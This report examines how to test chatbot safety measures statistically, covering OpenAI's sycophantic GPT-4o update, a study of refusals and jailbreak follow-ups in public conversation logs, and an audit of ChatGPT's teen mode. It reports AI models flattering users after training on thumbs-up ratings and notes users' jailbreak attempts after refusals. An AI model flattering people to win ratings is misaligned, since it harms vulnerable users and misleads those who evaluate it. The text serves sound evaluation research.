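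OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. It promised to block future launches on the basis of expert judgement even when A/B tests looked good.

### Why a smaller p-value would not have helped

The A/B tests seem to have measured users' preferences correctly, since users in the tests did like HH. A p-value measures the evidence for an effect on the recorded outcome, but not whether that outcome is the right one to record.

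Suppose a test has 50,000 users in each arm, and a flattering model raises the share of positive ratings from 90% to 91%. With one rating per user, the p-value is below one in a million. Suppose the model also raises the share of users with signs of heightened emotional attachment by a quarter, from 0.15% to about 0.19%. The company can't detect this increase without measuring attachment, however many users it adds. Even with that measurement, it should expect about 94 cases in the flattering model's arm and 75 in the other, and a one-sided test at the 5% level has only about a 42% chance of detecting the difference.

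Looking for the users who benefit most would have made matters worse. An effect model fitted to ratings would pick out the people who respond most strongly to flattery. A valid split-sample test could then confirm that the flattering chatbot "helps" this group, and the company might keep that version for the very people it should worry about.

The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to earn these ratings will tend to do well in a test that relies on them. Even without such a reward, a company creates the same pressure towards agreeableness if it repeatedly tests new versions and keeps whichever one brings users back most often.

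A test for sycophancy would have needed a suitable comparison too. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". A trial comparing HH with GG could have shown only how much worse HH was. To find out whether GG was already harming people, OpenAI would have needed to compare it with an older or less flattering model.

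It may also have had to test the whole update at once. OpenAI changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company suspects that the combination made the model sycophantic. It also saw cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, so users with long stored histories would be a natural group to name in advance.

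### Ratings now and outcomes later

Several of the trials show the same gap between users' immediate reactions and the outcomes a safety team cares about. Osmonbekov reports that in the French trial, the group who had daily conversations rated talking to AI about personal matters as more pleasant than the control group did. But the same people were lonelier after four weeks. A company that asked users only about the conversations would have concluded that talking to the AI was good for them.

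Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments on flattery. People who talked to a sycophantic AI were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the AI again, so a company that chose between versions by comparing return visits in an A/B test would choose the more harmful one.

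In the refusal experiment, people playing malicious roles were only about a third of a point less satisfied with full compliance than people playing benign ones. A refusal rule chosen only to maximise satisfaction would refuse nobody.

Immediate reactions can also make a change look worse than it is. In the UK advice trial, personal advice at first lowered people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies, but the difference did not last. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version was not connecting with users. If a trial had used daily visits as its measure of success, a useful safety measure would have looked like a failure.

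A company can use a short-term rating in place of a later outcome only if changes that improve the rating also improve the outcome. Finding that satisfied users are generally less lonely doesn't show this. The relationship also has to hold within each group of users, because flattery may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with delusions. The company could check by following some users from each arm for a month or more and asking them about loneliness, sleep or time with friends as well as about the chatbot.

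### Withholding a safety measure from a control group

A randomised trial of a safety measure leaves some users without it. If the measure is a crisis message, those users may be in danger, and the company knows this because its classifier has flagged them. Users of a live product may not know that they are in a trial. One objection to such trials is that a company that believes a measure could save lives should give it to everyone.

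But the belief may be wrong. The French trial tested daily conversations that some people promote as a remedy for loneliness, and the people who got them fared worse. A crisis message can put people off seeking help, and a break reminder can send someone to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Medical researchers usually regard a trial as acceptable when there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, which they call equipoise. Launching an untested measure to everyone also exposes people to risk, and makes any harm harder to detect because there is no comparison group.

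In the earlier example, a crisis message either lowers the rate of a bad outcome from 2.0% to 1.5% or raises it to 2.5%. If the message works, withholding it from half of the 21,800 flagged users in a trial leads to about 54 avoidable cases. If the message is harmful and the company launches it without a trial to the next million flagged users, it causes 5,000 extra cases. A trial with 80% power would prevent about 4,000 of those on average. By this rough estimate, the trial is worth running if there is more than about a 1.3% chance that the message is harmful.

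Counting cases is not enough to justify a trial. The 54 people did not agree to be worse off for the sake of a million others, and a company may owe more to a user it knows to be at risk than to future users. The calculation also depends on real uncertainty about which option is better. It therefore gives weak support for withholding a helpline number from someone who asks for one, and much stronger support for testing whether a long warning works better than a short one.

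A company can avoid much of the conflict by giving everyone basic protection and randomising only what it adds. The Koko trial did this by showing every flagged user the list of crisis services. Luettgau and colleagues gave every participant the filter for harmful advice and randomised the prompt. They recorded what the filter removed, so they could estimate how many people would have seen harmful advice without it, and nobody had to see any. This method can count bad replies but can't measure how a filter affects users. Partly for ethical reasons, they also studied single conversations in the general population instead of people in crisis, so the most vulnerable users remain untested.

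The company could also give the message to most users. With an equal split, detecting the fall to 1.5% takes 17,000 flagged users, 8,500 of whom don't get the message. If nine in ten users get it, the trial needs about 52,600 users, but only about 5,300 go without. However, if the message turns out to be harmful, more than 47,000 people will have received it.

The company can also stop early if the evidence becomes clear, provided it plans for this. If it checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 14%. Dividing the 5% among the checks keeps the rate at or below 5% but reduces power.

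Asking for consent answers part of the objection. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to let some users opt in to an early testing phase. A company could randomise a safety measure among such volunteers, and the test would be valid for them. But people who volunteer to try new features may be more confident and less distressed than other users, so a group that the measure harms could be missing from the trial.

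## Evidence from conversation logs and outside audits

Most people who want to know whether a safety measure harms some users can't run a trial on a live chatbot or see data from the company's own trials. They can study published conversation logs, survey users or pose as users. The logs come closest to a randomised trial, because a chatbot's replies are partly random.

### Refusals that depend on chance

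A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so it can answer a request in one conversation and refuse the same request in the next. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) treats this as a natural experiment, meaning that something other than a researcher assigns a treatment more or less at random. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 contain the same word-for-word request for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once.

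Kireyev applied the idea to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four of the models appear in two samples, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset. The analysis covers only conversations whose first message has a risk score above a low threshold on OpenAI's moderation tool. Let $T$ be 1 if the chatbot's first reply is a refusal, as judged by another language model, and let $Y$ be 1 if the user then sends another message. Kireyev estimates the effect of refusing on the conversations that the model did refuse:

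$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1].$$

### Matching and weighting

Identical requests are too rare for a full analysis, so Kireyev also compares similar ones:

1. Software turns each first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, called an embedding. The risk score is added as one more number.
2. For the matched estimates, each refused conversation is paired with an answered one that has a similar embedding and risk score.
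3. For the main estimates, one model predicts each request's probability of refusal, $\hat e(X)$, and another predicts the chance that the user continues after an answer, $\hat m_0(X)$. Neither model makes predictions for conversations it was fitted to.
4. The estimate averages the gaps between what users did and what the second model predicted. Answered conversations get more weight if their requests resemble the ones that the model refuses.

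With $n_T$ refused conversations, the main estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_i \left[T_i - (1-T_i)\frac{\hat e(X_i)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right]\left(Y_i - \hat m_0(X_i)\right).$$

The paper's main text gives a formula for the average effect over all conversations, but its worked example uses this one. The chatbot refused one user's cartoon request, and the user sent nothing more. The predicted chance of that user continuing after an answer was 29%, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the sum. The user who got the episode also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing, and that conversation adds about +0.37. This second term corrects a prediction that was too high for people who make such requests.

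The method assumes that nothing outside the embedding and the risk score affects both refusals and users' decisions to continue. A jailbreak phrase, meant to trick the model into complying, could break this assumption if the embedding misses it, because the phrase may provoke a refusal and also be a sign of a determined user. The method also needs requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, so logs are least informative about the strictest safety measures. Kireyev left Llama-2-13b-chat out of the main results because it refused 68% of its risky requests and its refusals were too predictable.

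### What the estimates show

Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, refusals made users less likely to continue.

| Model and dataset | Effect of a refusal on continuing, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), WildChat risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), WildChat risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
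| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), WildChat risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, WildChat risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, WildChat general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WildChat risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
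| Llama-13b, LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, WildChat risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Judging by the intervals, all seven clear effects except Vicuna-13b's would remain significant under Holm's procedure across all 13 tests. Among the six unclear results, the interval for GPT-4.1-mini rules out all but a tiny effect, while the one for GPT-3.5-turbo allows a moderate loss or a large gain.

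Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once the analysis accounted for what they asked. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

The evidence that the effect varies between groups of users is weaker. GPT-4o's estimate is −7.6 in general traffic and −2.9 in the risky sample, which Kireyev takes as a sign that the effect of refusing depends partly on who the users are. But if the two estimates are independent, their difference is only 1.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.07). The effect also appears to shrink across the three dated GPT-4 versions, from −17.4 to −9.8, but that change is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

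Kireyev also calculates how strong a hidden cause of refusals would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 combinations, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within matched pairs in at least one analysis, which counts as strong evidence by convention. But two of the six are Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, where the main analysis shows no clear effect. Their high scores come from matching on the risk score alone, which in one case paired a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. This matching gave effects of −16.0 and −13.1 points, but most of both disappeared after adjustment for what people asked, so a result can pass this check and still be mostly confounding.

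### Leaving a conversation and being harmed

Continued messaging is a poor measure of whether a refusal helped or harmed a user. A person who asks how to hurt a neighbour and gives up after a refusal may be a success for the safety measure. A distressed person who closes the window may have lost a source of support or gone to call a friend. Someone who gets a dangerous answer may stay and ask for more.

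A user who leaves a conversation may keep using the chatbot. In the three largest risky WildChat samples, 77 to 84% of matched pairs came from the same network address, which Kireyev uses as a proxy for a user. Some people paste a refused request into a new conversation, so an abandoned conversation and one that continues can both come from the same person.

Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages users sent after refusals. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, 20% were jailbreak attempts or other pressure, and 8% were complaints. After answers, 6.5% were jailbreak attempts and 1% were complaints. So most people who continue after a refusal are still trying to get what they asked for.

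Such persistence probably explains the positive estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. In that sample, 41% of the messages after refusals were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different addresses, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9 points, and its interval included zero.

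Repeat users also make a large log less informative than the same number of independent conversations. The GPT-3.5-turbo sample has 29,936 conversations, but allowing for repeat users multiplies the standard error by 6.55, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 700 independent conversations.

To find out whether refusals affect persistent users differently, a safety team would have to define that group from earlier conversations, for example by how often each person retried requests.

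### What an A/B test would measure instead

Kireyev argues that A/B tests of refusal rules face ethical and practical limits. To test a looser rule, a company has to answer risky requests that its current rule would block. Businesses that use a model through another company's service usually can't change its refusals, and switching models would also change the style, speed and ability. Once a model's maker has withdrawn it, nobody can run a new trial on its users.

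The ethical objection is weaker for borderline requests. If a chatbot already answers a request half the time, a trial that randomly refuses it half the time gives out no more answers than before. Kireyev agrees that when a company can run an A/B test, it is better for measuring effects on a whole population.

| | Conversation logs | A/B test of a refusal rule |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Whether the model refuses one request | Which rule a user's chatbot follows |
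| What decides it | The model's random choice of words | The company's coin flip |
| Whose effect it estimates | Refused conversations, for requests the model sometimes answers | Everyone in the trial |
| Outcome | Whatever the log contains, such as the next message | Anything the company can measure, over weeks or months |
| Main weakness | Hidden causes of both refusing and leaving | Some users may get answers that the current rule blocks |

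The two designs could give different results even if both were carried out perfectly. One refusal may end a conversation, while people who spend months under a stricter rule may learn to ask differently or move to another chatbot.

### Randomization tests with unknown refusal probabilities

In a trial, the analyst re-draws assignments using the company's own rule. The equivalent for a log is each request's probability of refusal, which nobody recorded. Branson and Bind suggest that an analyst could use estimated probabilities instead, but they leave open when the test would be valid.

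Using identical requests avoids the problem. If the model and its settings stay the same, every copy of a request has the same chance of refusal, so for a given number of refusals, every way of distributing them among the copies is equally likely. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes shuffling within groups of identical cases as a well-known solution.

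Suppose two people made each of 20 requests, the chatbot refused one and answered the other, and exactly one person in each pair continued. If refusals make no difference, the person who was refused and the person who got an answer are equally likely to be the one who continued. If the person who got an answer continued in 15 of the 20 pairs, the one-sided p-value is 0.02.

The two conversations should come from different people. Someone who resends the same request until the chatbot answers always gets the answer last, so a shuffle would include orders that could never have happened. The analyst can keep only each person's first conversation with a given request. That leaves few conversations, and many of them may be jailbreak texts that circulate online.

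An equal shuffle is unsafe when requests are similar but not identical. In *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) simulated a treatment with no effect and matched people on four characteristics. The false-alarm rate of a 5% test appeared to rise as the sample grew, and a standard check for imbalance never detected a problem. In *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, Jin (2026) proves that under favourable conditions such tests are valid in large samples with up to three continuous characteristics, but can fail with four, far fewer than the 1,025 in Kireyev's data.

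The analyst can instead shuffle with unequal probabilities. In Pimentel and Huang's *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs* (2022), the probability that the first of two matched units is the treated one is

$$\frac{o_1}{o_1 + o_2}, \qquad o_i = \frac{\hat e(X_i)}{1 - \hat e(X_i)}.$$

The false-alarm rate is provably at most $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of assignments. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

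The errors can be large. For two identical copies of the cartoon request, Kireyev's models gave refusal probabilities of 0.559 and 0.497. The formula then gives the first copy a 56% chance of being the refused one, when the correct figure is 50%. With 100 pairs and an error this large in each, a 5% test is guaranteed only to keep its false-alarm rate below about 52%. The actual rate would probably be lower, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

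Better estimates would require much more data. Berrett and colleagues show that for a standard statistical model, the number of cases used for fitting must be much larger than the number tested multiplied by the number of parameters. With about 1,000 parameters, testing 200 conversations would require far more than 200,000 others for fitting, and Kireyev's largest sample has 36,410.

A company that still runs the same model can avoid estimating the probabilities, which is better, by submitting every logged request to the model again and recording which ones it refuses. Each round is a new draw from the true rule, so after 999 rounds the analyst can calculate an exact p-value with the plus-one formula from the earlier section. The null hypothesis is that refusing does not change any user's chance of continuing. For 5,000 first conversations, this takes about five million replies. Labelling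 them at Kireyev's price of $0.30 per 1,000 would cost about $1,500, in addition to the cost of generating them.

The company could run this test separately for groups chosen in advance, such as newly and previously flagged users. The test is exact only if the model version, its hidden instructions and any stored information about the user match those in the original conversation.

### A year of companion-chatbot use

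Surveys can measure outcomes that logs don't contain, such as well-being, but they usually have no random element. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less in-person time with other people, which was associated with lower well-being.

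The associations were small. One standard deviation more use at the start was indirectly associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. Early use had no significant direct association with later well-being. Later use, time with others and later well-being all come from the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to go out less and turn to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants are missing from the second survey, and the study had no comparison group of people who had never used the service.

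Differences between groups are even harder to interpret. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot about themselves. Unhappy people may have more to confide, so this pattern doesn't show that companionship harms people who confide in chatbots. People with smaller social networks were also more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

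### The audit of ChatGPT's teen mode

Outside testers can study a safety measure without data from the company by posing as the users it is meant to protect. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a teen mode, which adds extra protections to accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. The children's media organisation Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The results appeared in October.

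Psychiatrists had decided in advance that replies to 201 of the mental-health prompts should include a crisis resource. The table shows how often those replies included each kind of help, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gives any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
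| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Names a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Names a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Names a hotline, substance-use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

The overall fall in hotline referrals depends on the mix of prompts the testers chose. Real teenagers who ask mostly about drugs would get far more referrals than before, and those who ask about depression would get almost none.

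The audit also can't show that teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. Auditors could avoid this problem by running a small randomised experiment. They could flip a coin for each prompt to decide whether to send it from an account with teen mode or one without it, and do all the testing in the same weeks. A randomization test would then be exact for the hypothesis that teen mode does not change the replies. Auditors should also send each prompt several times, because replies vary by chance.

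Even a perfect audit would show only how the product responds to the type of user the testers pretend to be. The testers were not in danger, and none of them called or avoided a hotline because of a reply. The new replies could be better than the old ones if, for example, a teenager might ignore a hotline number but follow advice to talk to a parent. They could also be worse, and finding out requires outcomes from real users.

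Audits are better at finding protections that never switch on. Common Sense Media's testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI later said that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. Common Sense Media stands by its conclusion, but results from those accounts provide little evidence of how severe a conversation must be to trigger an alert.

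The evidence about age detection is clearer. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week while writing like young teenagers. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode, even after the testers repeatedly said they were 13. A trial of any size would miss real teenagers who use adult accounts if it enrolled only accounts registered to teenagers.

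The testers also came across one of OpenAI's own comparisons. Late in a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT showed a tester posing as a teenager two replies from a new version, with a request to choose the better one.
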